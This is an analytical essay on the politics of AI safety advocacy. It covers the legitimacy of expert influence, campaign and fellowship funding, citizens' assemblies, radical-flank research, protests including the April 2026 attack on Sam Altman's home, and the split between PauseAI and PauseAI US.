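The attacks of 2026 look like the backlash Ngo described. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, compared AI safety advocates to Marxist-Leninists. According to ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026), he accused both of claiming special knowledge that entitles an enlightened few to restrict everyone else for their own good. But ABC Color reported that Trump and his allies also see warnings about AI as a threat to economic growth and share prices, which would give them a reason to attack the warnings no matter who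 made them. The administration doesn't object to concentrated influence in general. AI executives who met Trump in autumn 2026 had given more than $220 million to his political fund and other projects, according to a Public Citizen analysis cited in Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*.

A later reviewer of *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* scored it zero. They thought any issue American voters care about becomes partisan under the current electoral system, so cooperative behaviour could do little to prevent a backlash. If so, Ngo's advice would have helped less than he hoped, though he could still be right about how a community with this much influence should behave.

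Ngo took the argument further in a talk to effective altruists. He said the community had spent its early years working out ideas and the next few trying to make something big happen. It now influences governments, so it can do as much harm as good. People also want AI safety for opposite reasons. Some want central control because they fear AI will let any small group build a biological weapon, while others want power spread out because they fear whoever controls AI will control everyone. A government agency that could veto any AI system would reassure the first group and horrify the second. Ngo's answer was to give AI regulation strong checks and balances, like those in a constitution.

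Ngo linked the first fear with Democrats and the second with Republicans. That division is too simple, because many on the left have campaigned for years to break up big technology companies. But the talk shows that a policy's legitimacy depends on what it does as well as who proposes it. Even an open, elected and popular movement could demand a law that puts too much power in one office.

### A right to a say, or a right to competence

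Most people find it natural that those who bear a risk should have a say in it. Superintelligence could kill everyone, so on this principle everyone should have a say, including billions of people in countries that will never build it. The political philosopher Robert Goodin has argued that if we take the principle seriously, almost everybody in the world should have a vote on almost everything. No existing institution comes close to giving people such a broad vote.

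David Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2008) gives a narrower argument, about authority within a single country. Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know more about which ones are better. But he denies that knowing more entitles anyone to rule: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He argues that authority over others needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept. Reasonable people can disagree about who is wise, so no group can claim power on the grounds of its wisdom. He still thinks democracy deserves obedience partly because it tends to make better decisions than chance would, and reasonable people can accept it without first agreeing on who is wise.

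Jason Brennan defends rule by the knowledgeable in *Against Democracy* (2016). He asks us to imagine a jury that ignores the evidence and convicts a defendant. The defendant would have a strong complaint even if the court had chosen the jurors fairly. Brennan thinks citizens have the same complaint against an ignorant electorate, because its decisions can also take away their freedom or their lives. He concludes that people have a right to competent decisions, and suggests trying systems that give knowledgeable voters more power, for example by giving extra votes to people who pass a test.

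Both philosophers are mainly writing about who should hold power. Neither argument applies in the same way to experts who only give advice.

| Premise | If experts rule | If experts advise |
|---|---|---|
| Some people know better than others (both accept this) | Essential | Also essential, or there is no reason to ask them |
| Knowing better doesn't give anyone authority (Estlund) | Defeats their claim to power | No objection, as long as officials can question and reject the advice |
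| People have a right to competent decisions (Brennan) | Supports expert rule if experts really would decide better | Supports asking for advice |
| A fair test can identify those who know better | Essential | Useful, but officials can also listen to rival experts |

The last premise is the hardest to satisfy in the case of AI, since even superforecasters misjudged its progress. Estlund raises a related worry, that any group chosen for its knowledge may share a bias that does more harm than the knowledge does good. The AI safety community is insular enough to face that risk.

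The truth-seeking strategy is therefore easy to defend morally when its followers only advise officials. It is harder to defend if an official understands so little that the adviser is really making the decision, or if the official hears from only one set of advisers. A pivotal act like the one MIRI imagined would plainly be rule by experts, and Estlund's objection would apply to it fully.

Neither theory supports the present arrangement, in which a few company executives decide how fast to build AI. Nobody elected them, and their financial interests give the rest of us a reason to doubt their judgement. Campaigners for a pause can argue that they are only asking others not to impose a risk on them, which needs less authority than imposing one. This argument is good but not decisive, because a long pause would also harm people, such as those with diseases that AI might have helped to cure.

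### How representative are the campaigners?

Movements often claim to speak for the public. AI campaigners have a good case for doing so on the general direction of policy, since most Americans want AI to slow down. But the campaigners are few and unrepresentative. Transformer described the people at Stop the AI Race's San Francisco protest in March 2026 as mostly men and nearly all white. It cited a report that women are more than twice as concerned about AI as men. Akshyae Singh of the Frame Fellowship, who grew up in India, doubted that a movement without people like him could find a solution that benefited him: "Like, how do you know how I feel?"

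Whether protesters represent the public matters less if they are only asking for something. A few hundred people have as much right to petition a government as a company does, and officials can ignore them. An unrepresentative crowd becomes a problem when its leaders claim a public mandate, or when a politician mistakes the crowd's fear of extinction for the public's main worry about AI.

Campaign funding raises a harder problem, because technology insiders are paying for both sides. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reported that the super PAC, Leading the Future, had received $50 million from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and others. The group planned to spend up to $125 million on candidates for Congress who favour a single national approach to AI regulation. Its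 advertisements could focus on subjects such as immigration and needn't mention AI. Public First, its rival on the safety side, hoped to raise $50 million, of which Anthropic pledged $20 million.

By the autumn, the two networks had spent $52.6 million on seats that were unlikely to change parties, according to a New York Times analysis that Common Dreams quotes. Candidates backed by the four largest AI funds almost always won, but the funds often chose front-runners, so these wins don't show that the money decided the results. It may still have bought the funds access to the winners. Brockman then told OpenAI's staff that he and his wife, who had given $25 million, had no plans to give more because the fund had become a distraction at work. Publicity can evidently make such spending less attractive.

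Anthropic may sincerely want stricter rules, but a voter who distrusts AI companies has little reason to feel represented when one of them pays for the campaign to regulate the rest. Grassroots groups with undisclosed donors, such as Pull the Plug and Irreplaceable, have a smaller version of the same problem. A hostile Stanford Review article, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, presents the whole case for slowing AI as the work of one donor network. Shared donors can help groups coordinate, but they don't show that the people who sign letters and join marches are insincere. Campaigns could address most of this suspicion by naming their large donors publicly.

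### The donor-funded advisers in Washington

Quiet influence on policy can anger people as much as a protest march does. In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, about a fellowship run by the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon paid the salaries of technology experts who worked for a year or two in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. Its money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. The three senators leading the Senate majority leader's work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

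Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, called it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on laws in which their funder had a stake. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the congressional ethics office, objected that the indirect funding seemed to him to hide who was behind it. He asked people to imagine a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign policy advisers through a foundation that looked independent. Researchers who study AI's present harms feared that the fellows would draw attention away from problems such as bias, and that licences for advanced AI would protect the biggest companies.

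The fellowship's defenders replied that:

- Horizon took no policy positions, didn't screen applicants for their views on extinction and didn't assign them to particular offices, according to its director, Remco Zwetsloot.
- Open Philanthropy had no role in choosing or placing fellows, and new rules would burden rich companies most, according to its spokesman, Mike Levine.
- Moskovitz would put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy.
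- The senators made their own decisions, according to their offices.

Some of these answers are better than others. Moskovitz's pledge addresses the suspicion that he wanted to get richer, but a donor who wants a particular policy has a stake in it even if he won't profit from it. According to a 2022 document, the fellowship would consider candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in catastrophic risks, though it also valued ideological diversity. Zwetsloot didn't say how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

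The story also covered RAND, a think tank with its own Open Philanthropy grants. Jeff Alstott, a researcher there, had shared a proposal for licensing AI with about 40 congressional staff and asked other recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said the proposal wasn't final. That may be true, but such secrecy makes it harder for critics to point out flaws before a proposal influences a bill.

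Other journalists repeated the charge. Lazzaro (2023), in a Fortune newsletter, called the influence covert. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. It quoted someone close to the institute as saying that fellows disagreed about effective altruism and export controls, and noted that some had publicly criticised apocalyptic arguments about AI. This suggests that Horizon wasn't simply placing believers. Briceno's (2026) Fox News article, *Top media outlets fail to disclose who is bankrolling their AI reporters*, made a similar complaint about journalism fellows whose funder has ties to an Anthropic investor. An outlet can easily remedy that by naming the funder beside the reporter's byline.

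Congress does need the help. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, the economist Samuel Hammond says that staff come to him knowing only that their boss wants to do something on AI. Companies are happy to brief them. Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025 and Google $16.5 million, though not all of it on AI. Without the fellows, Congress would probably hear more from the companies. Another nonprofit, TechCongress, has placed 140 technology experts in congressional offices. Its founder, Travis Moore, says in Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026) that Congress should have this expertise in-house. Zwetsloot also hoped that fellowships like Horizon's would one day be unnecessary. Permanent staff paid by Congress would be best, but until Congress hires them, fellows with varied, openly named funders are better than nothing.

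### Citizens' assemblies

The citizens' assemblies that Pull the Plug wants are meant to combine public standing with informed judgement. Organisers choose members by lot so that the group resembles the population, and experts from different sides brief them. MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026) reports that other campaign groups have joined the call for binding assemblies on AI. Few members of the public have done so. A petition for one closed in September 2025 with 85 signatures, according to Parallel Parliament's *Hold an urgent Citizens’ Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations*.

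South Korea used a close relative of this method in 2017 to decide whether to finish two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. President Moon Jae-in had promised voters to cancel them, but builders had already completed more than a quarter of the work. His government agreed to respect the conclusion of a citizens' panel. The process took three months:

1. A neutral committee surveyed about 20,000 people by phone and chose 500 who were willing to take part, balancing them by sex, age and opinion of the reactors.
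2. For about a month, the members studied material that supporters and opponents of the reactors had prepared.
3. In October, 471 of them met for three days to question experts, talk in small groups and answer a final survey.

At the start, 37% of the participants wanted to finish the reactors, 28% wanted to stop building them and the rest were undecided. At the end, 59.5% wanted to finish them and 40.5% wanted to stop. Moon accepted the result and construction resumed. A smaller majority, 53%, wanted South Korea to rely less on nuclear power. This matched Moon's policy, which the next president reversed.

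The panel changed a real decision on a technical subject, against the president's promise and the wishes of the anti-nuclear movement. It had two advantages that many assemblies lack: its question had two clear answers, and the government had agreed beforehand to respect the result. France's climate convention of 2019–20 had neither a simple question nor a firm commitment. Its 150 members, also chosen by lot, made 149 proposals. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but he immediately rejected three, and his government weakened many others. The members later rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average.

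An assembly on AI would be more legitimate than a march or a private briefing, but only if its organisers were fair. Whoever writes the question and picks the experts can steer the answer, so campaigners and AI companies would both have to help choose the witnesses, as the two sides did in Korea. Members would also have to be new to the subject. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a one-day event that brought together 99 people, but as a "stakeholder assembly", not a random sample of the public.

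An assembly asked "How should AI be developed?" would probably produce another list of 149 proposals. "Should Britain support an international ban on building superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be controlled?" is closer to the Korean question, and three months of deliberation would fit within even Rodriguez's deadline. Pull the Plug would have to be willing to lose, as the opponents of the Korean reactors did. Even a well-run British assembly would give no say to people outside Britain, who make up 99% of those who would bear the risk.

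## Can the two strategies be combined?

Careful research and mass campaigning call for different habits, so one compromise is to have separate organisations do each. Parts of this arrangement already exist, but it works only if the researchers stay independent of the campaigners and the public can tell the two groups apart.

### Four roles and a missing one

Da Rui and Fournes base PauseAI's version of the idea on a model that the activist Bill Moyer published in 2001. Moyer thought movements need people in four roles to last, and that they stall when one role is empty or crowds out the others.

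| Role | Job | Examples in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen | Understand the problem and treat concern about it as normal | Educators such as Rob Miles and experts such as Geoffrey Hinton |
| Change agent | Organise worried citizens into a group that politicians can see | PauseAI |
| Reformer | Brief officials and draft policy | ControlAI and MIRI |
| Rebel | Force the issue onto the agenda through defiance | Groups that draw on general anger at AI |

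They list five things a pause would need. They think PauseAI can help with three of them: public demand, political will in several major powers, and the ability to act quickly after a shocking event. They leave the other two, a technical plan and agreement among experts and other elites, mostly to experts and policy organisations.

But nobody in the model has the job of finding out whether the movement is right. Experts count as citizens whose agreement helps the cause, so an expert who concluded that a pause would backfire would have no place in it. A division of labour that protected research would have stricter requirements:

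- Researchers and campaigners have separate staff, so that nobody estimates a risk in the morning and tries to make it sound frightening in the afternoon.
- Researchers' funding doesn't depend on the campaign's success.
- Each group has its own reputation, so that one group's mistakes don't discredit the other.
- Researchers can say publicly that a campaign is wrong without losing their jobs or grants.
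- Campaigners correct themselves when the researchers are right.

Campaigners will probably find the last requirement hardest. Da Rui and Fournes say they would back a better way to prevent catastrophe if one appeared, but they also say a movement can't rally behind a carefully hedged set of options. If the evidence turned against a pause, PauseAI would have to change both its policy and its name.

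### MIRI becomes a campaigner

MIRI moved from research to public communication instead of leaving that work to others. In *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, a podcast interview with Holly Elmore, Shapira describes how its aims changed. Yudkowsky first wanted to build superintelligence, then to build a safe version, then to develop the theory that would make it safe. MIRI now says it is too late to hope for a technical solution any time soon, so it tries to win public support for an international treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

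MIRI's willingness to abandon its plans is a point in favour of truth-seeking norms. It is also a reason for caution, because MIRI later judged its earlier plans mistaken, and its present plan could be mistaken too.

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Lightcone helped with marketing, PauseAI US held launch events in about four American cities, and PauseAI announced a London party that its British branch was planning with ControlAI. The book became a New York Times bestseller. Elmore told Shapira that she still heard every day about people who had come to PauseAI because of the book, and that it had clearly affected Senator Bernie Sanders.

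The book's title states a simple message, and a reader who doubts it can check the long argument inside. But the title leaves no room for uncertainty. Even Elmore, who promoted the book, gives a 15–20% chance that humanity will somehow get lucky. If MIRI's researchers came to agree with her, they would have to contradict the title, which is their organisation's best-known sentence.

Elmore and Shapira had expected LessWrong users to celebrate the book, but according to Elmore, they were more excited about critiques. The team that runs the site replied that LessWrong was for sharing new ideas, not promoting books. Elmore felt betrayed, and says this led her to leave the rationalist and effective altruist communities.

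On Elmore's own account, though, LessWrong was doing what a division of labour requires. Lightcone marketed the book while people on its forum looked for mistakes in it. Anyone who wanted to know whether the book was right needed those critics, but the arrangement led a leading campaigner to stop trusting the researchers.

MIRI's pledge for a march on Washington is what Astral Codex Ten calls an assurance contract, in which people commit to coming only if enough others do, so nobody who signs risks turning up to find a few dozen others. The target of 100,000 is ambitious, at about a hundred times the highest estimate for PauseAI's largest London protest. The pledge is also an unusually honest way to campaign, because MIRI will find out how many people are willing to march before it claims to speak for them.

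### *AI 2027* and its hundred million readers

Lightcone Infrastructure's work on *AI 2027* is the best example of a truth-seeking organisation reaching a mass audience. Lightcone reports more than 9 million views of the scenario, and estimates that articles, videos and posts about it reached around 100 million people. The two most popular videos had about 9 million and 4 million views. The American vice president also read the scenario. Lightcone gives itself about 30% of the credit, for design and branding, and the rest to Scott Alexander and the AI Futures team, who wrote the scenario.

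The larger figure is a guess in a fundraising appeal, and many of those people may have watched only a short clip. Even so, *AI 2027* reached far more people than all the AI protests combined. It is a long, specific forecast that anyone can check against events, and its reach shows that a message doesn't have to be vague to spread.

In December 2025 Lightcone said that the scenario's timelines were too short, which put the year in its title in doubt, and that it disagreed with much else in the research and presentation. It had helped anyway because it thought concrete stories teach people more about the future than general warnings do. But corrections rarely reach as many people as the original claim, and Lightcone made this one in an appeal of almost 15,000 words, which only a tiny fraction of the scenario's audience can have read.

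*AI 2027* was among the most accurate forecasts in Todd's later review. If Lightcone had insisted on slower timelines before agreeing to help, the public might have received a worse forecast. A truth-seeking organisation can therefore reasonably publish claims it doubts, provided the authors show their reasoning and the publisher says where it disagrees, preferably on the same website.

The scenario's reach does not show that it influenced decisions. The vice president may have read it without changing his mind about anything. Lightcone thinks the attention did more good than harm but says this is far from obvious.

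### Do radicals help moderates?

A radical flank could make a movement's moderates look reasonable or make the whole movement look extreme. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 participants, reported in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*.

In the first experiment, participants read about one animal rights group and then about a second, moderate one, which was always described the same way. Some participants read that the first group held peaceful marches, while others read that it blocked traffic, poured animal blood on delivery trucks and in some cases advocated violence. The radical version raised average support for the moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25. In the second experiment, which was about climate groups and used a different scale, support for the moderates rose from 69.3 to 73.2.

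Both effects are small, at about 0.14 standard deviations. In the first experiment, radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them by 0.95 points, roughly four times the moderates' gain. Participants also read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which makes a contrast easier to notice than in real life.

In the first experiment, a more radical goal, as opposed to more radical tactics, had no clear effect on support for the moderates. PauseAI US expects most of its benefit to come from making milder safety measures more feasible, and Simpson and colleagues' results don't support that strategy. It could still work, because they measured support for groups rather than policies.

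Later studies of climate protest disagree about who gains:

- *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* tested reactions to a peaceful march, an office occupation, a transport blockade and damage to infrastructure among 8,001 French citizens. The more extreme the action, the more it reduced support for the activists, for joining the movement and for climate policies. Moderates gained nothing.
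- *They’re going too far*, an experiment with 1,407 Austrians, found that radicals did help a moderate group, but only when the moderates distanced themselves from the radicals' actions instead of endorsing them.
- Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two smaller studies, with 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain. Activists who blockaded and defaced property risked alienating the public, but the researchers found no evidence of harm to the wider movement.
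- Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) cites polls taken before and after a wave of protests by Just Stop Oil in 2022. British support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.4% to 53.7%.

The polls measured reactions to real protests, but other news may have contributed to the rise, and the fund that compiled the review supports this kind of activism. The French experiment is by far the largest of the four and the only one to report a loss of support for the policies themselves. That support matters more than the popularity of any group. Tactics may also affect donations. In *Do Words Matter*, Testori (2026) gave 1,907 participants the chance to donate part of their earnings to a climate charity. Exploratory analysis linked radical tactics to smaller donations, because people found the tactics less acceptable and less effective.

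The Austrian result is the most useful for judging a division of labour, because it suggests that moderates can't quietly benefit from tactics they refuse to criticise.

### Hunger strikes and direct action

AI's radical flank has mostly used peaceful tactics, some of them illegal. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters, and Michaël Trazzi soon started one outside Google DeepMind's office in London. Morgan reports that several news outlets covered the strikes but neither company responded. Reichstadter stopped after 30 days, and Futurism noted that Anthropic went on developing its models.

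The experiments provide little evidence about hunger strikes, because strikers endanger only themselves. The strikes may have helped build a network, since Reichstadter later joined the Stop the AI Race protest that Trazzi organised.

Stop AI also blocked and chained the doors of office buildings. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* describes a Stop AI protester climbing on stage at an effective altruism conference and calling the speaker, who chaired Anthropic's oversight trust, a murderer. Such stunts can draw a lot of attention to a few people. Formosa Deportiva reported that a video of a Pull the Plug member standing on a chair and making a speech at a London AI conference received 153,000 likes on Instagram. But likes come from people who already approve, so they don't show what everyone else thought.

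A group that recruits people for confrontation may also struggle to control them. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that in November 2025 OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to shelter in place after callers told police that another Stop AI co-founder had threatened to murder people at the company's offices. He had allegedly assaulted one of Stop AI's leaders during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. Stop AI says it removed both founders that year and has always been nonviolent.

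### The attack on Sam Altman's house

Early on 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly tried to break the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. Transformer reports that he had written online about the danger of extinction from AI, and that officers found a list of other AI executives' home addresses in his backpack.

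The suspect had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server over about two years. In one, from December 2025, he wrote that it was "time to actually act". PauseAI said that none of the messages explicitly called for violence and that he had never been a member. Stop AI said that he had asked on its forum whether talking about violence would get him banned, and that he stopped posting when told it would.

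Both groups condemned the attack. PauseAI called such violence morally wrong in *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*, and said that the organisation offers frightened people a hopeful, democratic way to act.

Goldman's article also reports a dispute over responsibility. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised these groups, argued that if prominent people keep insisting that extinction is imminent, some anxious young followers will turn to extreme action without being told to. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against conflating people who want regulation with people who want to destroy technology by force. He thought ignoring their concerns could itself feed resentment. Elmore said critics were smearing PauseAI US by falsely linking it to the suspect, who had posted on a global server separate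 from the channels her group uses to organise. One of Stop AI's leaders thought the attack made nonviolent organising more important, because organising gives people an alternative to violence.

Weiss-Blatt is right that a warning can influence people in ways the speaker doesn't intend. But nobody has established that these groups made the attack more likely, and we can't tell from one case whether they prevent more violence than they inspire. Her criticism also applies to researchers. Her example was Yudkowsky, whose book comes from an organisation that spent most of its history on technical work. Separating research from campaigning wouldn't address her criticism, because she objects to the claim about extinction whoever makes it. People who believe the claim can't honestly withhold it, but they can say whenever they make it that it doesn't justify violence.

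PauseAI quickly distanced itself from the attack, a response supported by the Austrian experiment. But a group will find it harder to look separate from someone who used its forum than from a rival organisation, and news reports described the two groups together partly because their names are so similar. Being linked to violence could do serious harm, since violent protests in the 1960s appear to have reduced votes for the protesters' political allies.

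### Why PauseAI split

Later in 2026, PauseAI's global organisation announced that it no longer endorsed the leaders of PauseAI US. Both organisations want a treaty and reject violence, but they disagreed about how to treat people who work for AI companies.

The global organisation criticises harmful actions but won't attack anyone's character. It says such attacks conflict with its commitment to nonviolence and alienate people it hopes to bring into discussions. Elmore thinks it is wrong to work for the companies, to defend them or to be friends with people who have a stake in them. She told Shapira that a researcher who had joined Anthropic was a sellout, and she has written about trying AI developers as the Allies tried Nazi leaders at Nuremberg.

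Readers of *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* summarised Elmore's reasons. She considers the situation an emergency and thinks polite criticism is easy to ignore. In her view, an angry confrontation may be the first step towards changing someone's mind, and publicly naming people brings in donations and volunteers. Shapira added that when Elmore goes further than anyone else, other people feel freer to speak.

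Yudkowsky replied that in the global organisation's position he would be frantic to cut ties, though he didn't endorse all its reasons. Scott Alexander also sided with the organisation, but told American readers they could join PauseAI US and put up with its flaws. Other readers found the rule against judging character absurd, because the public has to decide whether to trust the people who run AI companies. One of them defended criminal trials as the lawful alternative to violence.

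Elmore is right that a movement which never blames anyone may seem not to believe its own warnings. But her approach puts a division of labour between researchers and campaigners at risk. As one reader pointed out, safety researchers at AI companies could write papers for PauseAI to show politicians, but they are unlikely to help people who promise to put them on trial. Another reader suggested a better rule, under which organisations report what companies promised and did, and leave judgements of character to individuals.

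The split might help both organisations if it lets the public tell them apart, but their names are still similar. When da Rui and Fournes described PauseAI US as a separate entity in their appeal for funding, a reader objected that nobody could evaluate one organisation without understanding the other.

### Shared money

Separate names and staff don't convince outsiders that two groups are independent if the same donors fund both. Transformer considers it very hard to separate the public's idea of AI safety from effective altruism, since the two share donors and many prominent people. Humans First ran into this problem when it tried to divide its work by party. In spring 2026 it appointed the Republican activist Amy Kremer as its chair and decided to work only with conservatives, while its progressive staff left to start their own group. The Dossier, which is hostile to both groups, described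 them as one donor network with two brands. The article's tone is conspiratorial, but it correctly reports that Coefficient Giving has donated millions of dollars to the Center for AI Safety, where it says Humans First's founders worked.

Funders who avoid campaigners altogether cause a different problem, because they may still influence what campaigners say. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a major funder in the field, had given PauseAI US several small grants, but Elmore (2024), in *AMA PauseAI US needs money*, reported that the fund gave it nothing in that year's main round. A commenter on the PauseAI split said the fund had since blocked all grants for advocacy, and thought this had made PauseAI's global organisation overcautious about upsetting anyone.

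The same fund offered to add 12.5% to donations to Lightcone, up to $325,000. Lightcone had recently helped to market a book that calls for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, so a funder that refuses to fund advocacy groups can still support advocacy. PauseAI also relies on a big donor, since the Future of Life Institute is its largest single funder. Lightcone says many institutions ended or sharply cut their funding because of political or institutional constraints, not because they thought its work had become less valuable. Researchers who depend on a few cautious donors may learn to avoid controversy.

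### When the strategies help or harm each other

Campaigners help researchers when they spread summaries of work that the researchers have already published in full, so that sceptics can check the summary against the original. Researchers help campaigners by finding mistakes before opponents do. Both benefits disappear if researchers keep quiet to protect the campaign, or if campaigners treat every critic as disloyal.

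A more radical group is least likely to do damage if it stays nonviolent and doesn't share a name or a forum with moderates, and if moderates openly reject its tactics. Its actions may still reduce support for the policy both groups want, as happened in France. Moderates shouldn't encourage such a group in the hope of looking reasonable by comparison.

Funders could make the division more credible at little cost. They could promise researchers several years of funding that doesn't depend on their agreeing with any campaign, and pay someone outside the community to publish an annual review of campaigners' factual claims. Campaigners could then link to the full review from their own websites, including any errors the reviewer found.

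Even complete separation wouldn't protect the groups from a shared mistake. People at MIRI and on LessWrong, and many in PauseAI, learned about superintelligence from Yudkowsky's writing or from people it influenced. If his account is wrong in some important way, five independent organisations could repeat the same error while appearing to confirm one another. The reviewers would need to include people who have studied AI for years and never found the argument for extinction convincing.
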